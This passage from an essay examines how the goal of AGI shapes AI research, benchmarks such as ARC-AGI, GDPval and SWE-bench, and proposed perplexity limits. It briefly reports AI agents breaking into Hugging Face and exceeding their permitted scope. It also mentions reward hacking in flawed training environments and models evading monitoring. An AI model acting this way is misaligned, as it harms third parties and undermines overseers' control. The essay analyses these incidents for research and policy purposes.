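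$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time. A 10,000-token answer is correct less than once in 20,000 attempts, so long chains of reasoning should almost always fail.

The formula is valid, but its assumption that models cannot recover from errors turned out to be wrong. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero learn to check their work and try again. If a model repairs 99 of every 100 errors, an error rate of 0.001 per token effectively falls to 0.00001, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about 90 percent of the time. In 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

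LeCun's argument about data has held up better. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in roughly two million bytes a second through the eyes over about 16,000 waking hours, or about $10^{14}$ bytes in total. That is as much as all the text used to train the largest language models, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that a system cannot learn how the physical world works from text alone. But what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so the child receives much less new information than the total suggests, and people who are blind from birth also develop general intelligence. Developers have also addressed part of his objection by doing what it implies and training current models on images and video as well as text.

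In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun wrongly predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's models correctly answered a question about this scenario within about a year.

His alternative, which he set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A video generator tries to predict every pixel, including details such as the movement of leaves that nobody could foresee. A JEPA predicts an abstract summary instead. In Meta's video version, training reduces

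$$\left\lVert P\big(E(x)\big) - \bar{E}(y) \right\rVert_1 .$$

$E$ turns the visible part of a video, $x$, into a list of numbers. $P$ uses this list to predict the list for a hidden part, $y$, and the double bars add up the differences between the predicted and actual lists. If the network gave every video the same list, its predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, $\bar{E}$ is a slowly changing copy of $E$ that training does not adjust directly.

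Meta trained V-JEPA 2 this way on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm so that it could predict the effects of actions. To plan, the system predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses those that bring the predicted summary closest to the summary of a picture of the goal. Robots using it in unfamiliar laboratories successfully picked up and placed new objects 65 to 80 percent of the time. This supports LeCun's claim that machines can learn useful physics from video without language, but not his claim that language models are a dead end, because moving a cup is far easier than the programming and mathematics that language models can do.

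### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can produce broad competence but cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. They also expect useful human data to run out, whereas an agent that learns from the results of its own actions produces new data as it improves.

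Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to find which ones worked. In 2024, it and a geometry system together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on what happens in the world. In ordinary RLHF, a person might judge a cake recipe by reading it, whereas a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake. If a user wants to get fitter, a network could combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton also worry that a system trained to think like people will inherit their mistakes. For example, a machine trained to imitate human reasoning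 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits.

Their proposal faces the problem that defeated OpenAI's Universe, whose agents knew too little to find a reward by chance. Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution, which equips animals with a great deal before they start learning for themselves. Sutton had told Patel a month earlier that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, so it has no real goal and nothing to correct itself against.

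Results since then support parts of both views. In July 2025 a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad within the official 4.5 hours, working entirely in ordinary language. AlphaProof had relied on people to translate the problems into formal code and had taken up to three days to solve some of them. A language model had overtaken the more specialised system in a year, but Google had trained it with reinforcement learning, as Silver and Sutton would have advised. Language models have since produced results on open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that imitation limits them to what humans already know. Learning continuously from long experience in the world would still be a much larger change than rewarding correct answers during training.

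Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and his company and LeCun's each raised about $1 billion in the first half of 2026. Sutskever has also moved away from the usual approach. In November 2025 he told Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models still generalise much worse than people do. The founders of these three well-funded labs all want to build human-level or superhuman AI, but they disagree about the main idea that is missing.

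### Problems with the comparison

These labs influence one another's models, so they can't be treated as independent experiments. Kimi K2 copied much of DeepSeek-V3's design, and Mistral released a similar model a year after DeepSeek had published all the details. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. It attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot alone. If the accusation is right, some of the similarity between models comes directly from training one model on another's answers.

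People carry methods between labs as well. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mistral's came from DeepMind and Meta. In July 2025, Meta named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, chief scientist of its superintelligence group. Researchers who change labs bring habits and knowledge suited to the old lab's goal, and the new lab can use them for another purpose.

Shared hardware also narrows the choice of methods, as Hooker's hardware lottery would predict. Most of these labs train on Nvidia's GPUs. Google has its own chips, but in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them, so that difference is shrinking.

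The differences between labs are no easier to interpret, because labs with different goals also have different budgets. Anthropic has raised a total of $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Ai2's largest recent award, $152 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia in 2025, is about a thousandth of that. Ai2 could not train a frontier model or run thousands of research agents on it even if its directors decided to pursue AGI.

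## Do tests of general intelligence steer model development?

Labs that disagree about AGI still publish scores on many of the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. The goal of AGI could influence engineers through these scores even if the engineers never think about AGI. Someone turns a definition of AGI into a test, a lab's leaders decide the score matters, and researchers make whatever changes raise it. OpenAI planned to work this way in 2016, when it based its first metric on Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

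Researchers can steer a model towards a test without training on the test itself. They compare many experimental versions of a model before releasing one, and they may keep the versions that score best. They can also write thousands of similar tasks and use them for reinforcement learning, which influences the model much more. This works best when software can mark the answers, so a test that needs a panel of experts to mark it is a poor training target, even if it captures the idea of AGI well.

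### From definitions to scores

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which rates systems on performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the six levels of performance, which run from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, a system that outperforms everyone. A Level 1 or "emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better. Level 2 requires a system to match the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 the 90th and Level 4 the 99th. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo reached the narrow version of Level 4 by playing Go, but no system had reached the general version, which covers most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI.

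*Levels of AGI* did not choose the tasks or supply a test, so a lab could not have trained a model to get a higher rating. The levels are more useful for planning, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* uses them to map a route from emerging to expert AGI. In a later DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues try to supply the missing measurements.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives an AI system a single score from 0 to 100 percent, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. Ten abilities count for up to 10 points each. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from people's results on many kinds of mental test. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 gained the most in reasoning (from 0 to 7), mathematics (4 to 10) and hearing (0 to 6). Both models scored 0 for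 storing long-term memories.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 percent on processing speed gets 9 points for it even if it can't remember anything from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Because the scores are added, a lab can also raise its total by working on whichever ability is easiest to improve. If the ten scores were multiplied instead, GPT-5's total would be zero, and improving its other abilities wouldn't raise it until researchers had fixed its memory. However, Hendrycks and colleagues published their score in October 2025, two months after OpenAI released GPT-5, so it cannot explain that model's strengths.

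OpenAI's own test comes closest to the definition of AGI in its Charter. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. Models improved roughly linearly over time, and the best were approaching the experts in quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, matching or beating the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI published the test even though a competitor's model was ahead, which suggests that it took the measurement seriously.

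GDPval does not test whether systems are "highly autonomous", as the Charter's definition requires. Its tasks come with full instructions, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. It is also expensive to score, although OpenAI released 220 tasks and an automated grader. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra a year later. If the Charter guided OpenAI's model development, the company would probably have wanted to publish one, though it did report results on other tests of office work.

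### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI series is the best-known attempt to measure progress towards AGI. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the series, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. By this definition, a high score on a familiar kind of exam is weak evidence of AGI, because practice can produce it. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes ARC-AGI as a test of generalisation to new tasks, rather than of skill at tasks a developer can prepare for.

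The puzzles in the first two versions use grids of coloured squares. In one puzzle, each example pairs a grid of green lines on a black background with an answer in which every black square enclosed by the lines has turned yellow. The test taker sees a few such pairs and then must produce the exact answer for a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, such as continuing a pattern or moving an object until it hits a wall, so memorising one rule helps little with the others. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

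| Version | Launched | Main ability tested | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Finding an unfamiliar rule from a few examples | GPT-3: 0% (2020) | Early version of o3: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Combining several rules | o3: 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring a game and discovering its goal | Frontier models: under 1% (March 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (November 2026) |

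Making language models larger barely improved their scores on the first version of the test. GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024, four years after GPT-3 scored zero. Chollet and colleagues report that a public competition raised the best score on a private set of puzzles from 33 to 55.5 percent that year. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computing power.

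The first version had a serious weakness, because a program could solve many of its puzzles by trying huge numbers of simple grid operations. Together, entries to a 2020 competition solved nearly half of the private puzzles, mostly in this way. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 tried to exclude such puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the new version as targeting compositional complexity. For instance, a puzzle may require several rules at once, or a rule that changes with the context. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 on its medium setting solved 53 percent of the first version and 3 percent of the second. Scores below 5 percent may reflect luck or incidental patterns, so 3 percent is hardly different from zero.

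ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games, in the series' first major change of format, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A player receives no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, work out the aim and plan how to achieve it. People can solve all the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by comparing the number of actions an AI system took with a human baseline:

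$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

A system can score at most 115 percent on a level, and it scores zero on any level it doesn't complete. If the human baseline is 10 actions and a system takes 100, it gets 1 percent for that level. A model could therefore finish some levels and still score under 1 percent overall, as frontier models did at the launch.

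Six months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game and carries out its moves, and ARC Prize scored Astra with two of them. With the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7 percent. An adapted harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, and the score rose to 99.9 percent. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness with the result. But the adapted harness contained no solutions to the games, so it seems fairer to say that Astra could solve nearly all of them when its reasoning was preserved.

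### Practice or general progress

Labs have put ARC-AGI material into training. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the early version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training tasks, or about 300 puzzles. The rules allowed this because those tasks are meant for learning the format and the scored puzzles are different. OpenAI researchers said the puzzles made up a tiny part of a much broader training set.

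ARC Prize reported that, according to OpenAI, the o3 model released in April 2025 was different from the one ARC Prize had tested earlier, had not been trained on any ARC-AGI data, and was tuned for chat and product use. The released model scored 53 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI. The two models' scores are not directly comparable, because the earlier model also used more computing power. Still, OpenAI accepted a lower score on a test of AGI to sell a more useful product, which suggests that the test had a limited influence on its training.

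The evidence about Google is harder to interpret. In December 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 "green" in its reasoning. This is the colour ARC-AGI assigns to 3, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers, with no reference to colours or the test. Gemini must have learned the colour code from ARC-AGI material during training. Google may have included that material deliberately, or it may have been in the training data only because many web pages discuss the puzzles.

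General progress explains more of the improvement on ARC-AGI than practising for the test does. OpenAI was already working on reasoning models by 2023, and ARC Prize launched its public competition in June 2024, so the competition did not lead OpenAI to the method that later beat the first version of the test. Models also improved on other tests during the same period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. If labs had mostly been practising for ARC-AGI, there would be no reason to expect a similar acceleration on other tests.

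ARC-AGI-3 could still be an exception. Its designers released a preview in July 2025, eight months before the full version, so labs had time to build their own simple games and train models on them. Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. A model might learn to do this from programming and mathematics, or from playing thousands of similar games. OpenAI could find out which by training a version of Astra without such games and testing that version on ARC-AGI-3.

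The series has clearly steered the people who enter its competitions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and that the winner scored 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent the year before. Their programs can run without an internet connection, so they do not depend on a large lab's online model. The teams wrote this software for this particular test, so the score was plainly their target.

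Even a perfect score would not settle whether a system is AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed by Astra but challenged Greg Brockman's claims that it was AGI. Marcus expected Astra to do best where software can check the answers and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Tests with paying customers

Programming tests have had a much more visible effect on training. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, published SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python software projects. For each problem, a model receives the project's code and a description of the fault, then writes a fix that must pass the project's tests. At first, the best model solved about 2 percent of the problems.

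A benchmark like SWE-bench needs little change to be used for reinforcement learning, because it already provides a problem, an environment to work in and automatic grading. In December 2024, Jiayi Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 similar tasks for training agents. Two months later, researchers at Meta reported that a model they had trained with reinforcement learning on records of past software repairs solved 41 percent of a checked subset of SWE-bench. These projects show each step in turning a measure into a training target, while those steps can rarely be traced for tests of general intelligence.

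The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments, which often imitate ordinary workplace software. Anthropic now has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). No lab is known to have spent a comparable amount on abstract puzzles.

OpenAI used both kinds of test to introduce its new model in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with charts for five benchmarks, and only ARC-AGI-3 comes from an organisation that presents it as a measure of the distance to AGI. The others cover mathematics, scientific computing, programming and office automation. The announcement then describes Astra filling in forms and updating customer records. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, while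 its predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI also changed the software around the model to make it faster. This speed benefits customers waiting for an answer but doesn't raise an ARC-AGI-3 score, which is based on the number of actions rather than the time taken.

Some customers run their own tests. The same announcement quotes the maker of the coding agent Devin, which found that Astra's results on an internal benchmark were the best so far. To keep this customer, a lab has to do well on a test it may never see in full. Training a model for a public benchmark will not be enough, although training it on programming in general probably will be.

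OpenAI also built a test in response to an accident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when OpenAI tested it without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Customers and governments had seen the original failure, and OpenAI didn't need a definition of AGI to decide what to measure.

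Models that program better also help OpenAI and Anthropic automate their research. But Cohere and Mistral train models to write code without trying to build AGI, so customer demand is enough reason for a company to pursue these scores.

Any single benchmark guides model development for only a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this pattern in MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model could hardly score much higher unless it had been trained on the answer key, and companies stopped reporting results. In February 2026, OpenAI also stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset of a programming benchmark, after it found faulty tests and signs that models had been trained on the solutions.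 Labs kept working on programming because their customers still wanted it.

### Perplexity as a limit

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity to hold development back. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, and it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. OpenAI's newest models had a loss of under 0.8.

Pachocki wrote in November that he expected further transformative abilities when the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

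Altman and Brockman extended the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, can become relative to people. Labs could relax the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would first have to show they had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not propose a number for the first limit or name anyone to check that labs obeyed it.

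A shared limit on loss would require companies to measure loss the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. The first company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its loss is 0.80 per token. The second splits it into 1,250, so its loss is 0.64. A minimum of 0.70 per token would stop the second company but not the first. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this particular difference.

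Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He called pretraining loss "an excellent research tool" and published his own company's figures, but he objected to basing a limit on it. According to 凤凰网, which gives the fullest account of his reasons, his first was that the loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning.

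Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat. A lab could avoid the limit by adjusting its training in ways that raise a model's perplexity without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model could be very capable without using the letter Z, but if it gave Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite on any test containing a Z. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

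Kaplan's third objection is that labs unable to lower the loss any further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. A model trained in a badly designed environment can learn to exploit its flaws to earn rewards, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that Kaplan also worries labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues add that these unused methods could leak, or produce a sudden jump if a lab broke the agreement. They still favour a limit, because they think even an incomplete one would slow progress and could lead to a better standard.

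There is good evidence that labs can make progress without lowering the loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from OpenAI's figures that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading labs, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. But labs were also free to improve pretraining during the period Ivanov studied, and under a limit they would probably invest more in reinforcement learning.

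Besides the loss, Kaplan proposed tracking the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on the last of these would directly restrict work that OpenAI and Anthropic have both made a priority.

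## Does the AGI goal distort research?

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure and limit the progress of general AI, but both are trying to build it. Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues object to the goal itself. In a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, they describe six "traps" that keep the AI research community from choosing good goals, and urge the community to stop using AGI as its guiding aim.

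They accept that these problems also affect research unrelated to AGI, but claim that pursuing AGI makes each of them worse. Establishing this would take evidence that the problems are worse in research aimed at AGI than in similar research with other aims, or that they grew as AGI became a more popular goal, because examples of bad AI research can't show either.

### One word for several goals

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a trap they call the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word for different goals can appear to agree when they don't. They compare AGI with fairness, which has several conflicting mathematical definitions. Many computer scientists now accept that choosing one involves a judgement about values, but people who talk about AGI are often less careful about how they define it.

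Eryk Salvaggio, one of the 16, gives an example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), which follows a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. They start by defining AGI as a system that can do basically anything a person can do at a computer, but better. Several definitions later, they settle on systems that can replace people in "cognitively demanding jobs", a definition that Salvaggio points out could include calculators.

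This objection is specific to AGI, and OpenAI's documents support it. The company has used the term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, for a profit target of about $100 billion, and for a personal assistant. The effect on research is less clear. Engineers can't train a model towards an undefined goal, so labs replace it with a narrower one, such as OpenAI's games metric in 2016 or its automated researcher in 2026. The confusion probably does more harm outside the labs, because investors and governments can't check how close a company is to what it has promised.

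A vague goal also has advantages. If OpenAI's founders had defined their mission precisely in 2016, they would probably have defined it in terms of games and robots. Because the mission was broad, they could move people and computing power to language models without abandoning it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that many people value AGI because it gives the field a large, unifying aim. Such an aim can keep a group working together for years while its methods change, but it also lets the group count almost any result as progress.

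### Loose claims and careful measurements

Another trap is "supercharging bad science". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that vague goals lead to experiments whose claims nobody can prove wrong. They also say that researchers confuse building something that works with explaining why it works, and present exploratory findings as tests of a hypothesis. In one of their examples, researchers credited a model with "imagination" because it could link specific objects to a more general visual context. Even if the model made these links, that doesn't show it has anything like human imagination. Salvaggio similarly argues that a bridge bearing weight doesn't confirm that bridges understand gravity.

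Most of the evidence for this trap is about machine learning in general. The typical paper the researchers criticise reports that a new method beats older ones on a benchmark, and such a paper could just as easily be about filtering spam. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 75 percent of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was impeding research, but the question did not mention AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a plausible reason why pursuing AGI would make the problem worse, but they do not test this by comparing papers about AGI with other papers.

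Labs pursuing AGI have also done some unusually careful science. OpenAI's scaling laws, for example, were precise enough for DeepMind to test them and find a mistake. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to checking the labs' claims today. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, found that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their models and datasets. Competition is enough to explain this, since a company that sells language models would want to keep its methods secret whatever its ultimate goal.

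### Values in technical definitions

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe "presuming value-neutrality" as the trap of presenting a goal as purely technical when it depends on social or ethical choices. They cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. Its formula gives the most weight to environments that a short program can describe. Noughts and crosses needs a far shorter program than a hospital ward, so it gets vastly more weight, although most people would rather have a machine that was useful on the ward. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence with health and well-being, since defining any of these involves judging what is desirable.

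The criticism applies to that formula, but the values in other definitions of AGI are more explicit. OpenAI's Charter, for example, puts economic work first. Researchers with no interest in AGI also make hidden value judgements. A team that ranks systems for reading X-rays by average accuracy gives little weight to mistakes on rare diseases.

Concern about AGI also led some researchers to study values earlier than they otherwise might have, most clearly with RLHF. This is one of the better arguments for AGI as a research goal. But Salvaggio thinks work on "alignment" turns political disagreements into technical problems and leaves most people out. OpenAI's use of judgements from about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT gives him some support.

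The argument from safety also doesn't show that anyone should try to build AGI. A person can study the dangers of a technology without wanting to create it, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in the book that Christiano and colleagues cited. The labs contributed engineers, computing power and, later, models for testing safety methods. Whether that help was worth the extra danger depends on how much the labs' other work speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems.

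### Luck, incentives and promotion

In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt a goal that has too little scientific, engineering or social merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's economic definition of AGI as one example and the pursuit of top benchmark scores as another. Top scores bring money and prestige even when they are weak evidence of how a model performs in real use. They also describe how the field neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.

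The neglect of neural networks shows how much a field can lose by favouring the wrong approach, but it happened long before AGI became a popular goal. Benchmark chasing is also common throughout machine learning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that ARC-AGI has become one of the benchmarks being chased, but programming tests, which matter to paying customers, seem to have influenced the training of large models more. The goal of AGI may even discourage benchmark chasing, since GPT-2's developers gave up competitive scores on most tasks for the sake of generality.

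Other critics think talk of AGI is mainly promotion. In a December 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Brian Merchant argued that AGI gave OpenAI a powerful story for investors and customers while the company was still looking for a way to make a profit. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), argued that uncertainty about AGI helps sustain speculative investment, and that promises of a transformed civilisation make democratic oversight seem out of date. Fortune (2025) observed that predictions of AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy.

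The promise of AGI has helped labs raise money, but it can still be sincere. OpenAI's founders also relied on the idea in private emails about how many chips to buy, although those emails were partly a pitch to a donor. Pachocki's decision in 2026 to put self-improvement ahead of mathematics is harder to explain as promotion, because a proof of a famous conjecture would have been excellent publicity.

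The two criticisms also conflict somewhat. If AGI were only a story for investors, it could not mislead a lab's researchers about what to study. It could still change their work through funding, because a lab that raises billions of dollars by promising AGI can afford experiments that need enormous computing power and will probably prefer them to cheaper ones.

### What general systems leave undecided

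Developers create "generality debt" when they rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, how to test it and who should benefit. The name comes from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its success on data unlike its training data. They think most papers leave the intended meaning unspecified.

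Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres point out that engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions. A bridge has a maximum load, and a drug has a dose and a list of illnesses it treats. Nobody can specify such limits for a system that its makers advertise as able to learn and act in any environment. Salvaggio adds the example of people who use more energy now in the hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis later.

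This objection, unlike the complaints about benchmarks, is closely tied to general systems, and events since early 2025 have strengthened both sides. General training has proved very useful for difficult, specific work. A version of Gemini overtook DeepMind's specialised AlphaProof within a year, and language models have since produced results on open problems in mathematics. These results are a good defence of general methods, and they make it much harder to argue that generality is too vague to be worth pursuing.

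A developer cannot learn from these results what a general system should be allowed to do. OpenAI built its test of whether models stay within their permitted scope only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This looks very much like generality debt, since a program that could only translate French could not have failed in this way. But the danger came from flexible agents with access to computers, and a company that built such agents only to sell office software would have incurred the same debt.

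### Who chooses the goals

"Normalized exclusion" means that some people, academic disciplines and institutions have little say in what AI researchers pursue. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. They say the error still occurred more than eight years after people first reported it. The example is good evidence that leaving people out can lead to bad technology, but it is weak evidence about AGI because companies built the software to sort photographs.

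They argue that AGI's supporters promise systems for countless communities but consult very few of them. They cite OpenAI's $100 billion profit threshold, which measures success by what customers pay. Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little part in setting the goal, although most people agree that AGI would transform work. OpenAI did involve professionals in GDPval, but asked them to write and judge tasks, not to decide whether automating those tasks was a good idea.

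Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also accuse AGI researchers of ignoring what psychologists and cognitive scientists know about intelligence. Two recent frameworks, one by Burnell and colleagues and the other by Hendrycks and colleagues, are exceptions because they draw on psychology.

Unequal access to computing power is the best-documented form of exclusion. Stanford HAI finds that industry now produces more than 90 percent of notable AI models. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines the influence of industry funding on about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It identifies this funding from companies named in the papers' acknowledgements, which gives a minimum figure because some authors don't name their funders. The share of papers with industry funding rose from less than 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to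 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none.

This does not show that company money makes a paper influential. Companies may fund researchers who were already likely to write influential papers, and those researchers also get more computing power. It also does not show that the goal of AGI attracted the money. Most of the increase came before GPT-3, and many of the largest companies in AI research, including Microsoft and IBM, did not have AGI as their mission. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the fall after 2020 may mean companies were publishing more of their work outside conferences.

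The goal of AGI probably did contribute to the inequality indirectly. It was part of the reason OpenAI built GPT-3 so early, and once such models worked, a university group needed far more money to take part in the same research. But general models also made some research cheaper. A group that once needed thousands of labelled examples can now write an instruction or adapt a free model from DeepSeek, though it can't choose what that model learned during pretraining.

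### Has research become narrower?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that a loss of variety in research could be a sign that the field is repeating its mistake with neural networks. Several groups have tried to measure variety, but they did not test whether the goal of AGI reduced it.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used software to identify the topics of AI papers in a large public archive. One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, combines how evenly researchers spread their work across topics with how different the topics are. In its basic form it is

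$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of work on topic $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$. If a field divides its papers evenly between two completely different topics, with a distance of 1, $D$ is 0.5. If 90 percent of the papers are on one topic, $D$ falls to 0.18. If the papers are evenly divided but the topics are close, with a distance of 0.2, $D$ is only 0.1.

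By this measure, the variety of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. Papers involving companies were less varied than other papers, even when Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of the same size. In a separate analysis of 188 organisations, companies still covered a narrower range of topics after the researchers adjusted for how many papers each organisation had published.

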